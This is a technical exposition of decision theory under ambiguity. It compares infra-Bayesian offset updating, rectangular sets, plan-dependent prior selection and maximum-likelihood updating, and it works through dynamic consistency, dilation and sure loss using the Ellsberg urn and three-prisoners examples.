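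### Why the infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking

For an infra-Bayesian agent, the strong form follows from the definition of the update. Let g be the plan and let f be any act with the same payoffs as g outside E. Before the news, a pair (m, b) in the agent's set values f at

m(f on E) + m(g off E) + b.

The update deletes the weight outside E, adds m(g off E) to the offset, subtracts a constant c and divides by the factor P. The updated pair therefore values f at

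[m(f on E) + m(g off E) + b − c] / P.

The first three terms are the value that the same pair gave f before the news. Since c and P are the same for every pair and P is positive, the pair with the lowest value before the news also has the lowest value afterward. Taking the minimum over all pairs gives

V(f given E) = [V(f) − c] / P,

which is the equation from the previous section, rearranged. The right side rises with V(f), so the agent ranks all acts that match g outside E exactly as it did before. Strict preferences stay strict, and indifference stays indifference.

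The proof requires P to be positive, since otherwise the update is undefined. It also requires the agent to have used g's own payoffs outside E, because the first three terms add up to the earlier value of the whole act only in that case.

### Why a set of priors cannot do the same

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule can satisfy the strong form in every decision problem if it leaves the agent with maxmin preferences over a set of ordinary priors on E. Their proof uses the same urn, with a payoff of 1 on yellow and prizes above 1. It also works with payoffs between 0 and 1 if yellow pays 1/2.

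Consider four acts, written as their payoffs on black and red. Before the news, the agent is indifferent within each of these pairs:

- (1, 1/2) and (13/16, 3/4), both worth 2/3
- (1, 0) and (11/16, 1/4), both worth 11/24

In both pairs, the second act pays 1/4 more on red, which makes up for a loss of 3/16 on black in the first pair and 5/16 in the second. Extra payoff on red is worth less in the first pair because red already pays at least as much as yellow, so the worst urn is the one with only 30 red balls. In the second pair, red pays less than yellow, and the worst urn has 50 red balls.

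Suppose the agent holds a set of priors on black and red after the news, and let β be the lowest probability of black in that set. All four acts pay more on black than on red, so the prior that gives black probability β is the worst for each. Indifference within the first pair requires β × 3/16 = (1 − β) × 1/4, which gives β = 4/7. Indifference within the second pair requires β × 5/16 = (1 − β) × 1/4, which gives β = 4/9, so no set of priors can satisfy both conditions.

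The infra-Bayesian agent can satisfy both because its two pairs from the previous section weight black and red in the ratios 4 to 3 and 4 to 5, the two rates of exchange the ranking requires.

A set of priors cannot always satisfy even a modest strengthening of the weak form. Hanany and Klibanoff consider the requirement that a strict preference for the plan must not become indifference after the news. In their example, with payoffs scaled down, yellow pays 1/3 and the agent can choose any mixture of (1, 0) and (1/3, 2/3). The best plan is (2/3, 1/3), worth 4/9, while the sure payoff (1/2, 1/2) is worth 31/72.

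After the news, (1, 0) beats the plan if β is above 1/2, and (1/2, 1/2) beats it if β is below 1/2. The agent sticks to the plan only if β is exactly 1/2, and then it is indifferent between the plan and the sure payoff, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the plan. An agent with a set of priors can satisfy the weak form, but only if its choice of priors depends on the decision problem.

### When the agent records the wrong payoff

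The guarantee for the infra-Bayesian update fails if the agent records the wrong payoff for the branch that did not happen. If yellow would have paid 1 but the agent records 0, it bets on black instead of red, as it would under the geometric rule, and loses 1/12 by the standard it used before the news.

Smaller errors can go unnoticed. If the agent records a payoff of 3/4 on yellow instead of 1, it still prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, as planned. But suppose it has to choose between an act that pays 1 on red and 3/4 on black, and another that pays 3/4 on red and 1 on black. With the true payoff of 1 on yellow, the first is worth 44/48 and the second 43/48, so the agent plans to take the first. With 3/4 on yellow, the first is worth 39/48 and the second 40/48, so after the news the agent takes the second.

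Consistency also doesn't improve a bad plan. In the coin example from the previous section, an agent that plans to say "heads" in both cases has no reason to change either reply alone, even though saying "tails" in both cases would raise its worst case from 1/4 to 1/2. To do better, the agent has to change both replies together, which it can only do by comparing whole plans before the toss.

### Reversals from rebuilding the set

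In all these cases, the agent starts with one set of priors and applies a rule to it. In practice, an organization may instead construct a new set each time data arrive, as when a retailer re-estimates demand and puts a new margin of error around the estimate. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan 2026) shows that this can also overturn a plan, even if the organization updates its central estimate by Bayes' rule.

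In Yan's example, the state is high or low, and the probability of "high" lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with a central estimate of 0.5. A signal that is right 80% of the time then points to "high", which raises the central estimate to 0.8. Updating every prior in the original set gives a range from about 0.63 to 0.90, but the agent discards this range and builds a new one from 0.7 to 0.9.

The agent must choose between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low. The risky option is worth about 0.26 under the updated original set, so the agent should take the safe payoff. It is worth 0.4 under the rebuilt set, so the agent takes the risky option.

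This reverses the plan the agent would have made before the signal, at least if it receives nothing when the signal points to "low". Both plans have their worst case when the probability of "high" is 0.3. The signal then points to "high" with probability 0.38, so planning to take the safe payoff of 0.3 is worth 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114. Planning to take the risk is worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Under the full Bayesian rule, the agent would have kept this plan, so the update rule isn't the reason the agent dropped it. Offsets wouldn't help, because the consistency proof assumes that the agent's pairs after the news come from the pairs it had before. Starting with a rectangular set wouldn't help either. In such a set, the agent can choose the probabilities of the signals and the conditional probabilities after each signal independently. Rectangular sets make full Bayesian updating consistent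 for a fixed series of signals, but Yan points out that they don't stop the agent from later replacing the set.

The mismatch is easiest to see in the odds. The signal multiplies the odds of "high" by 4 under every prior, so updating the original set leaves the ratio between its highest and lowest odds at 49/9, or about 5.4. In the rebuilt set, the ratio is only 27/7, or about 3.9, so the agent's beliefs are more precise than the signal alone would make them.

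Yan shows that this conflict is hard to avoid. If signals can be arbitrarily weak and can shift beliefs in every direction, a continuous method of rebuilding matches prior-by-prior updating only if the set keeps the same size and shape on a log-odds scale. Statisticians usually want the set to converge to the right estimate instead as data accumulate. When that estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1, a method can do this and still match Bayesian updating only if the set always had a single member.

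Yan calls the resulting loss, measured by the original set, the price of relearning. In a single step, with payoffs between −1 and 1, this loss is at most twice the largest difference between the values the two sets give the same act. In the example, that difference is about 0.14, and the loss after the signal is about 0.04.

Yan doesn't claim that the original set was better informed. If that set was needlessly wide, replacing it may be wise, and the loss reflects only a change in the agent's standard. But an agent that rebuilds its set after every signal cannot also rely on its earlier plans.

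### As much consistency as the evidence allows

*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) accepts some reversals as a consequence of learning about the priors and tries to prevent the rest. The agent in this model holds a set of plausible priors but ranks acts by only one of them, a best guess called the benchmark prior, and uses the full set only when it learns something. It is therefore not a maxmin agent and would not make Ellsberg's choices.

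After an event, the agent keeps the plausible priors that gave the event its highest probability, as under the maximum-likelihood rule. If several remain, it conditions each on the event and selects the posterior closest to the Bayesian update of the old benchmark. Suleymanov measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

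The result depends on which events have a known probability. In the urn, these are "black" and "red or yellow", which divide the states into two cells. For sets of priors that satisfy certain regularity conditions, the new probability of a state s in a cell K after event A is

[π(s) / π(A and K)] × [upper(A and K) / sum of upper(A and L) over all cells L],

where π is the benchmark prior. The agent divides probability between cells according to their upper probabilities, and within each cell in the same proportions as before.

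One of Suleymanov's examples illustrates both parts. It has four states, with benchmark probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 2/8. The first three form one cell and the fourth forms another. The agent learns that the third state is false. Some plausible priors had given that state a probability of 0, so the first two states together can keep their cell's original probability of 3/4. The agent divides this in the old ratio of 3 to 2, which gives the three remaining states probabilities of 9/20, 6/20 and 5/20.

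After this news, the agent still carries out a plan to bet on the first state rather than the second, whatever the prizes, because the two states' relative probabilities are unchanged. It may not carry out plans that compare states in different cells. For example, it had considered the second and fourth states equally likely, but it now prefers to bet on the second.

In the running urn example, suppose the agent's best guess is 40 black, 36 red and 44 yellow balls, and it considers the same range of 30 to 50 red balls plausible. It plans to bet on black. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it adopts the urn with 50 red balls, gives red a probability of 5/9 and switches to red. By its original benchmark, the switch lowers the expected payoff by 4/120, or 1/30, whatever yellow pays. If it had learned instead that the ball was not black, the news would have had the same probability under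 every plausible prior, and the agent would have kept its benchmark and all its plans.

Suleymanov calls this behaviour maximally dynamically consistent. The agent follows Bayes' rule after any event that lies within one cell or consists of whole cells. It can depart from the rule only when the news rules out part of a cell and leaves states in another. But the behaviour is maximally consistent only if we assume the agent takes the maximum-likelihood step. An agent that simply updated its benchmark prior by Bayes' rule would carry out every plan, but would learn nothing about which of its plausible priors to trust.

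These reversals have a different cause from those of a maxmin agent. Suleymanov's agent switches because it takes the news as evidence that the urn has few yellow balls. It ranks acts by a single prior, so the payoff on yellow never acts as a hedge, and recording it in an offset would change nothing. Suleymanov cites an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues in which about one in five ambiguity-neutral subjects violated dynamic consistency. That finding fits the model, but other departures from Bayes' rule could produce the same choices, so it doesn't show that the subjects were reasoning about likelihoods.

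## Can plans be kept without an offset term?

An agent can carry out its plans and still hold an ordinary set of priors after the news, but it has to give something up. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002) keeps the full Bayesian rule but restricts the sets of priors an agent may start with. Hanany and Klibanoff allow any starting set, but let the agent's plan and its other options determine which priors it conditions.

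### Rectangular sets

When yellow pays 1, the full Bayesian agent plans to bet on red but gives up that plan after the news, because extra yellow balls no longer make up for missing red ones. This can happen because the original set links the probability of yellow to the proportion of black and red among the other balls.

A rectangular set has no such link. Suppose the agent will learn whether E has happened. The set C is rectangular if, for any three priors m, p and q in C, it also contains

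m(E) × p(· | E) + m(not E) × q(· | not E).

So the agent can take the probability of E from one prior and the conditional probabilities after each answer from two others, and the combination is still one of its priors.

For longer sequences, Epstein and Schneider fix an event tree that lists what the agent can learn at each date. At every point, the agent has a set of probabilities for the next piece of information. These sets can be chosen freely, and combining their members in every possible way produces exactly one rectangular set of priors for the whole tree.

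With a rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case for each part of a plan separately and then put the parts together:

V(f) = min over m in C of [m(E) × V(f | E) + m(not E) × V(f | not E)].

Here V(f | E) is the value of f under the full Bayesian rule. Epstein and Schneider state the formula for an agent that consumes something at every date:

V_t = min over m of [u(c_t) + β × (expected value of V_{t+1} under m)],

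where c_t is consumption at date t, β is a discount factor, and m ranges over the probabilities for the next step.

Consistency follows from the first formula. If two acts pay the same outside E, they have the same V(f | not E). As long as every prior gives E a positive probability, a higher V(f | E) raises the expression in brackets under every m, so it also raises the minimum. The agent therefore ranks these acts the same way before and after learning E, which is the strong form of dynamic consistency.

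Epstein and Schneider also prove a converse. Suppose an agent has maxmin preferences at every point in the tree, considers only what can still happen, and prefers one act to another now if it will prefer that act whatever it learns next. Together with some less controversial conditions, these assumptions imply that the agent's set is rectangular and that it uses the full Bayesian rule. They therefore settle the choice of update rule, much as consistency settles it in favour of Bayes' rule for an agent with one prior.

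The result holds only for the event tree that the agent started with. The urn's original set is already rectangular if the agent is going to learn whether the ball is black. Black has a probability of 1/3 under every prior, and the probability of red given "not black" ranges from 3/8 to 5/8, so the set already contains every combination of the two. A full Bayesian agent would carry out all its plans after that news, but it can abandon a plan if it instead learns whether the ball is yellow, or whether it is red. If every prior gives every colour a positive probability, no set with more than one member is rectangular for two of these questions at once. The agent therefore has to know which question will be answered before it can choose its priors.

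### The urn's rectangular hull

Every set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, called its rectangular hull. For the urn, let m be the probability of "not yellow" and c the probability of black given "not yellow". In the original set, m ranges from 7/12 to 3/4 and c from 4/9 to 4/7, but the two are linked because m × c is always 1/3. The hull allows every combination of m and c within these ranges. In each of its priors, black has probability m × c, red m × (1 − c) and yellow 1 − m.

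| Probability of "not yellow" | Black given "not yellow" | Black | Red | Yellow | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/12 | 4/7 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | yes |
| 3/4 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | yes |
| 7/12 | 4/9 | 7/27 | 35/108 | 5/12 | no |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 9/28 | 1/4 | no |

The probability of black now ranges from 7/27 to 3/7, as if the urn could hold from about 31 to 51 black balls, even though the agent knows that it holds 40.

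| Act | Value over the original set | Value over the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 7/27 |
| Bet on red, yellow pays 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bet on black, yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Bet on red, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 4/7 |

Of these two bets, the agent now plans to choose black whatever yellow pays, and it does so after the news. It is consistent because it no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's choices. Epstein and Schneider work through the same construction for a 90-ball urn and acknowledge that making the agent consistent reverses an intuitive preference. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

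The hull also distorts the value of bets that involved no ambiguity. A bet on black that pays nothing on yellow is worth 1/3 under every prior in the original set, but an agent that uses the hull values it at 7/27, or about 0.26, and would rather have a sure 0.3.

A smaller rectangular set wouldn't solve this. For black to keep its probability of 1/3, m × c must equal 1/3 for every combination of m and c in the set, which is possible only if m and c each have a single value. An agent that insists on both the known number of black balls and a rectangular set is left with one prior, and so with no ambiguity.

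### When is it reasonable to add priors?

Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences. The second set can also reflect how the agent reasons, for example by working backward from later choices. On this reading, the extra prior in the hull only reflects that the agent assesses the chance of yellow and the chance of black separately, each at its worst. It doesn't mean that the agent believes the urn might hold 31 black balls. This explains the extra prior, but the agent still chooses a sure 0.3 over the bet on black.

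The defence works better when uncertainty arises one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider's example is a quantity that moves up or down by 1 each period, where the agent has only a range for the probability of an upward move. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and a bet pays 1 if the next two moves are in opposite directions. If one unknown probability governs both moves, the bet's probability of winning is at least 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a rectangular set, the probability can change after the first move, so the second move may have only a 0.4 chance of going the right way, and the bet is worth 0.4. The lower value is sensible caution if conditions can change between periods, but excessive if the agent knows they can't.

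Another approach is to treat the original set as information the agent receives from outside. According to *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, a consistent agent's own priors must form a rectangular set even when the information is not rectangular, so the agent may adopt priors that the information excludes. Under additional axioms, the agent's set of priors stays within the rectangular hull of the information.

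Faro, in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, recommends the enlargement for a panel of experts, such as climate scientists, who must choose between two policies. If the experts all agree which policy has the higher expected utility, the panel adopts it. Otherwise it adopts the policy with the better worst case. This procedure can become inconsistent when information arrives partway through, so Faro enlarges the set of beliefs to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn example, this could overturn a unanimous judgement, because all the original priors favour the bet on black over a sure 0.3 but some of the added ones don't.

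Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, proposes a test for statistical problems, where an agent sees data about an unknown quantity and then acts. Updating on each possible result by the full Bayesian rule and then choosing the action with the best worst case is equivalent to planning in advance with the rectangular hull. The test is whether the hull leaves the agent's original beliefs about the unknown quantity unchanged.

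In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the official's own population is within 1 of that. The official is also sure that the expected effect in their own population is 0. A signal then indicates which effect the study population had. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time.

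Before the signal arrives, a plan to approve the policy whatever it shows has an expected effect of 0 under every prior. After a bad signal, the worst expected effect is −1.8, under a prior that puts the effect at −3 or 3. After a good signal, the worst is 0.6, under a prior that puts it at −1 or 1. The two signals are equally likely, so the hull values the plan at −0.6. With a perfectly accurate signal, the value would fall to −1. A more accurate signal thus lowers the value of a plan that ignores it, because the hull uses one prior after a bad signal and another after a good one, a combination that was not in the official's original set.

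If the official drops the belief that the expected effect is 0, this no longer happens. The worst expected effect of always approving is then −1 before the signal, from an effect of −3 in one case and 1 in the other. After the signal, the worst expected effects are −2.2 and 0.2, which also average −1.

Lim proves a general version for sets in which every prior gives the data the same probabilities. The proof groups together possible values of the unknown quantity that the data cannot distinguish. The hull preserves the original beliefs exactly when each group has a fixed probability and the distribution within each group can vary independently of the others. The belief that the expected effect is 0 violates this condition because it links the two groups. If the effect is very bad in one, it must be very good in the other.

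The hull can still enlarge the set when the condition holds, because it allows the distribution within a group to vary with the signal. Lim regards this as genuine caution, because no data could rule out such variation. Lim also shows that, for sets that meet the condition, more informative data never lower the value of choosing by the worst case after each result.

The theorem doesn't cover the urn, whose priors assign different probabilities to yellow, but the urn's hull fails the same test. The hull drops the constraint that exactly a third of the balls are black, which the agent knows. Adding priors is reasonable when the agent knows nothing that connects the different stages of its problem, but it is hard to justify when the agent has to ignore a known count.

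### Choosing priors to support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff leave the original set alone, so the agent still makes both of Ellsberg's choices. After the news, it conditions only some of its priors, and the plan g that it chose helps determine which. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List the feasible acts that pay the same as g outside E.
2. Find the supporting priors, those under which g has at least as high an expected value as every act on the list.
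3. Pick one supporting prior r and condition it on E.
4. Add as many other conditioned priors as desired, provided that g is worth at least as much under each as under r, and that the resulting set is closed and convex.

The agent then evaluates g using r, the retained prior that gives g its lowest value. Every other act on the list has a value no higher than g's under r, and its worst-case value is no higher than its value under r. So g remains optimal, as the weak form of dynamic consistency requires.

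The procedure needs a supporting prior to start from. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that one always exists if the agent can also choose any mixture of its options, for instance by tossing a coin. If g has the best worst case among all the mixtures, it is also the best option under at least one of its own worst priors.

Step 4 allows many rules. Hanany and Klibanoff single out the one that keeps the largest set, because it shows how much uncertainty the agent has to give up to stay consistent.

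In the urn example, when yellow pays 0, the plan is to bet on black. The supporting priors have at most 40 red balls, and after the news the largest set gives black a probability from 1/2 to 4/7. When yellow pays 1, the plan is to bet on red. The supporting priors then have at least 40 red balls, and the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 1/2.

Even when yellow pays 0, an agent that can mix bets must drop some priors to keep its plan to bet on black. A full Bayesian agent prefers black to red after the news, but it values black at only 4/9, while an even mixture of the two bets guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. It would therefore choose the mixture. If the agent drops the urns with more than 40 red balls, black is worth 1/2 and the mixture is no better.

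Hanany and Klibanoff show that a rule cannot simply give black and red even odds in both situations, although both ranges include 1/2. They add a third option, the hedge, which pays 19/36 on both black and red and leaves the yellow payoff unchanged. Before the news, the hedge is worth about 0.31 when yellow pays 0, compared with 0.33 for black, and about 0.65 when yellow pays 1, compared with 0.67 for red, so the agent's plans stay the same. After the news, even odds would make each bet worth 1/2, less than the hedge, and the agent would give up both plans.

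| Yellow pays | Plan | Probability of black, without the hedge | Probability of black, with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | black | 1/2 to 4/7 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| 1 | red | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

With the hedge available, the two sets have no priors in common. In both situations the agent has received the same news about the same urn and has the same three options, but every prior it keeps favours black in one and red in the other. These sets are hard to read as the agent's beliefs about the urn. Hanany and Klibanoff themselves suggest that, from a psychological point of view, consistent updating can be seen as rationalizing earlier choices.

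Robust control, a method that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted to economics, also uses the plan to decide which priors to keep. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the agent starts with all priors within a certain distance of a reference model and finds the worst one for its plan. After the news, it keeps the priors whose conditional distance from the reference model is no greater than the worst prior's. The agent will carry out its plan, but its ranking of other acts can change.

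Epstein and Schneider object that an agent whose only aim was to keep one plan could do so with a single prior, the worst one for that plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's procedure also allows this, since the agent may stop after step 3. The agent therefore needs another reason to keep more priors, such as its attitude to choices it hasn't yet faced.

### Why the other options matter

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that some plans will fail if the updated set depends only on the original preferences, the event and the chosen act. The update must also take the rejected options into account. The dependence on the plan might be tolerable if the agent needed to remember only the plan.

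The urn can illustrate this. Suppose yellow pays 0.5 and the agent plans to take the act that pays 0.75 on black and 0.5 on red. Consider two different menus that contain this act:

- all mixtures of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7)
- all mixtures of (1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7)

In both menus, (0.75, 0.5) is the even mixture, and before the news no other mixture is better. On the first menu, the agent can trade 0.15 on black for 0.2 on red, in either direction. Let β be the lowest probability of black among the priors the agent keeps, which it uses to evaluate acts that pay more on black than on red. The agent has no reason to make small trades in either direction only if β × 0.15 equals (1 − β) × 0.2, so β must be 4/7. On the second menu, the trade is 0.25 on black for 0.2 on red, so β must be 4/9. No single set of priors meets both conditions, even though the event and the chosen act are the same.

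Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can ignore a rejected act if another feasible act has the same payoffs outside E, does at least as well in every state of E, and does better in some. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) provide algorithms for these updates and describe them as easy to implement.

The agent can also update in a way that doesn't depend on which of several equally good plans it chose, but it may then lose all its remaining uncertainty about the probabilities. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, four plans are tied. Choosing one of them leaves the first state with a probability between 0.125 and 0.6, and choosing another leaves it between 0.6 and 7/9. A set that works whichever plan the agent chose must put the probability at exactly 0.6.

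These rules protect the plan only against options that the agent foresaw, so an unexpected option can still make the agent depart from the plan. Suppose yellow pays 0 and the agent expects to choose only between black, red and their mixtures. After the news, it keeps a range of 1/2 to 4/7 for black. If someone unexpectedly offers the hedge, the agent takes it, since 19/36 is more than 1/2. It would have chosen black over the hedge if it had considered both before the draw. An infra-Bayesian agent values black at 4/7 in this situation and turns the hedge down.

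When the original set is rectangular, Hanany and Klibanoff's largest-set rule coincides with the full Bayesian rule. For example, if the agent can mix its bets, its best plan under the urn's hull is an even mixture of black and red. That mixture is worth 1/2 under every conditioned prior, so the agent has no reason to drop any of them. The two approaches therefore agree wherever Epstein and Schneider's applies. When the set is not rectangular, Epstein and Schneider's approach changes the agent's original preferences, while Hanany and Klibanoff's changes its later priors.

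### How the offset rule escapes the impossibility result

Hanany and Klibanoff's procedure protects only the chosen plan. The four acts in the previous section showed that no rule that returns an ordinary maxmin preference on E can preserve the agent's full ranking in every problem, because the point at which the worst prior changes differs before and after the news.

Before the news, if yellow pays 1/2, the worst prior changes when the payoff on red crosses 1/2, and so does the trade-off between red and black. An extra 1 on red makes up for a loss of 3/4 on black when red pays more than 1/2, and for a loss of 5/4 when red pays less.

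After the news, an agent with ordinary priors over black and red changes its worst prior only where the payoff on red passes the payoff on black. It can have both rates of exchange, but it switches between them in the wrong place. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this problem disappears when yellow pays 0 or 1. Red can't pay less than yellow's 0 or more than yellow's 1, so a single prior preserves the whole ranking.

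The offsets return the switch to its original point. When yellow pays 1/2, the infra-Bayesian agent's two pairs give an act the same value exactly when red also pays 1/2. Without the offset of 1/8, the pair from the urn with 30 red balls would never give the higher value.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that the impossibility remains even if the agent only has to preserve comparisons between its plan and other acts, as long as these include acts that were never on offer. For example, suppose yellow pays 0.5 and the plan is (0.7, 0.6), which is as good as (0.9, 0.4) before the news. For the plan to stay at least as good as nearby acts that were tied with it, β has to be 4/7. But then (0.9, 0.4) is worth 24/35 after the news and the plan only 23/35. The infra-Bayesian agent values both at 0.7.

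The impossibility result covers every rule whose updated preferences meet three conditions: they have the maxmin form, they ignore payoffs outside E, and they rank sure payoffs as before. If every prior gives E a positive probability, the offset rule meets the last two conditions but violates the first. Hanany and Klibanoff defend the first by arguing that properties that are reasonable for preferences before the news should also be reasonable afterward. Kosoy and Appel can accept that principle, because infradistributions describe the agent's preferences at both stages. They reject only the assumption that the form shared by both stages must be maxmin over ordinary priors.

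The ranking predates infra-Bayesianism. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler had used it as a rule for updating preferences. After an agent chooses plan g and learns that event E occurred, it should prefer one act to another exactly when it preferred the first before the news, with both acts' payoffs outside E replaced by g's. Hanany and Klibanoff report a result by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that seems to make this rule useless for ambiguity. If preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after the news, the rule forces the agent to act as if it had a single probability measure, so the agent can't make Ellsberg's choices.

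The offset rule avoids this conclusion because the updated preferences break another of Savage's axioms, which requires that the size of the prizes not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. When yellow pays 1/2, the infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent between betting on black and on red if a winning bet pays 1 and a losing one pays 0. If a losing bet pays 1/2 instead, the bet on black is worth 13/16 and the bet on red 3/4, so the agent strictly prefers black. The agent carries out every plan, but after the news its bets no longer show which colour it considers more likely.

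## Which rules make beliefs less precise whatever is learned?

Under the classical rules, an agent's updated probabilities still express its beliefs, so one can check whether news makes them more or less precise. When the agent learned that the ball was not yellow, the full Bayesian rule moved the probability of black from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 4/9 and 4/7. If the agent had instead learned that the ball was yellow, it would have been certain that the ball was not black. With only three colours, any question about the colour has at least one answer that identifies it exactly, so a belief can become less precise whatever the answer only if there are at least four states.

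### Dilation, contraction and sure loss

Suppose the agent is about to learn the answer to a question, and the possible answers E are mutually exclusive and cover every state. Gong and Meng distinguish three ways in which the probability interval for an event A can behave. In their strict form:

- **Dilation:** lower(A | E) < lower(A) and upper(A | E) > upper(A) for every answer E.
- **Contraction:** lower(A | E) > lower(A) and upper(A | E) < upper(A) for every answer E.
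- **Sure loss:** lower(A | E) > upper(A) for every answer E, or upper(A | E) < lower(A) for every answer E.

None of these can happen to an agent with a single prior that uses Bayes' rule. Its prior probability for A is a weighted average of its probabilities for A after each possible answer, so those probabilities can't all be higher than the prior or all be lower.

Contraction is as odd as dilation, because if every answer would rule out the same values, the agent could have ruled them out without asking. In *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) use the term constriction for contraction and show that an agent can produce it without any evidence, for example by picking the highest-entropy member of its set.

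### A fair coin and an unknown fight

The earlier example of the boxer and the wrestler also contains a dilation, which affects the coin but not the fight. Let X be the result of the coin toss and Y the result of the fight. The witness reports that X = Y, meaning that the two matched (heads and the boxer, or tails and the wrestler). The agent's set contains every joint distribution in which the coin is fair.

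Under one of these priors, the boxer is certain to win, so a report that X = Y means the coin landed heads. Under another, the wrestler is certain to win, and the same report means tails. The full Bayesian rule keeps both priors, so the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. A report that X and Y differ has the same effect.

Dempster's rule leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 after either report, because the report narrows heads and tails to one state each, and each state keeps a mass of 1/2. Maximum likelihood also gives 1/2, because it keeps only the prior under which the report was certain. The geometric rule is undefined here, because each report has a lower probability of 0.

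This dilation can lower the agent's expected payoff. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 1 on heads, and after the report someone offers to swap it for a certain 0.1. The bet was worth 1/2 under every prior. After either report, a full Bayesian agent that judges options by their worst case values the bet at 0 and accepts the swap. Abandoning the plan to keep the bet lowers the expected payoff by 0.4 under every prior, whereas abandoning the plan in the urn example lowered it under some priors and raised it under others.

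An infra-Bayesian agent, which records what it expected from the branch that did not happen, refuses. Suppose it hears that X = Y and had planned to keep the bet after the other report. Keeping the bet now completes a plan worth 0.5. Swapping completes a plan that pays 0.1 if X = Y and otherwise depends on the coin. The worst prior for that plan is the one in which the boxer always wins, because the agent then gives up its bet exactly when the coin has landed heads. It receives 0.1 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the plan is worth 0.05. (The last step of the update divides both values by 1/2, giving 1 and 0.1, which doesn't affect the choice.)

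As before, the update does not correct a bad plan. If the offer is 0.99 and the agent had planned to keep its bet after the other report, it again refuses to swap, because swapping after only one report is worth 0.495. Swapping after both reports would have been worth 0.99.

### The three prisoners

In the second example, prisoners A, B and C are awaiting execution. The authorities have chosen one of them at random for parole, so each has a 1/3 chance of living. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. The guard, who cannot lie, names B. A wants to know whether this changes his own chance of living.

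The story leaves out which name the guard would give if A were the one to live. Let δ be the probability that he would say "B" in that case. The probability that A lives and the guard says "B" is then δ/3. The probability that C lives and the guard says "B" is 1/3, because the guard has no choice. So

p(A lives | guard says "B") = δ/(1 + δ).

The familiar answer of 1/3 assumes δ = 1/2, but nothing in the story supports that value over others. If δ can be anything from 0 to 1, the full Bayesian rule gives A a range of chances from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule and maximum likelihood both set δ to 1, which makes the guard's statement as likely as possible, and give 1/2. The geometric rule sets δ to 0 and gives 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the guard says "C".

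| Rule | Heads, after either report (before: 1/2) | A lives, after either name (before: 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0 to 1, dilation | 0 to 1/2, dilation |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/2, no change | 1/2, sure loss |
| Dempster's | 1/2, no change | 1/2, sure loss |
| Geometric | undefined | 0, sure loss |

A "sure loss" is a guaranteed loss of money. Before the guard speaks, an agent that uses Dempster's rule gives A's death a probability of 2/3, so it would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if A dies. Whatever the guard says, the agent then gives A's survival a probability of 1/2, so it would pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if A lives. The two bets cost 1.05 and together pay exactly 1, so the agent loses 0.05 whether A lives or dies. Under the geometric rule, the agent would buy the bets in the opposite order and could lose more.

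Gong and Meng trace these losses to assumptions that cannot both be true. After "B", Dempster's rule assumes that a guard free to choose always says "B", and after "C" it assumes that he always says "C". The full Bayesian rule also combines incompatible cases, though it does not assume that either one holds. No single prior gives A a chance of 0 both after "B" and after "C", because a chance of 0 after "B" requires δ = 0, which makes the chance after "C" 1/2.

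Rectangular sets rule out dilation because they already contain every combination of one measure's probabilities for the news with other measures' probabilities given the news. With a rectangular set, the lower probability of A before the news is an average of its lower probabilities after each answer, so it can't be higher than all of them. But the smallest rectangular set for the prisoners gives A a chance between 0 and 1/2 from the start, so the agent never has a precise belief about A, even though it knows that the parole was random.

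A wide interval can still allow a clear decision. Suppose A can trade places with C. This is then the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant may switch doors after the host has revealed a goat. C's chance of living is 1/(1 + δ), which is between 1/2 and 1, while A's is at most 1/2, so switching doesn't lower A's chance under any prior. Under Dempster's rule both chances equal 1/2, so A is indifferent.

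### Which rule is most prone to each problem?

Gong and Meng prove that these results hold beyond the examples. Under the full Bayesian rule, contraction and sure loss are impossible. Some prior in the set gives A its lowest probability. That probability is an average of the same prior's conditional probabilities of A given each possible answer, so at least one of them is no higher. The lower bound therefore cannot rise after every answer, and a similar argument shows that the upper bound cannot fall after every answer.

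The full Bayesian rule is the most prone to dilation, because its interval always contains the intervals from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. If either of those rules dilates an event, the full Bayesian rule dilates it too. It also dilates an event whenever the other two rules produce sure losses in opposite directions, as they do for prisoner A.

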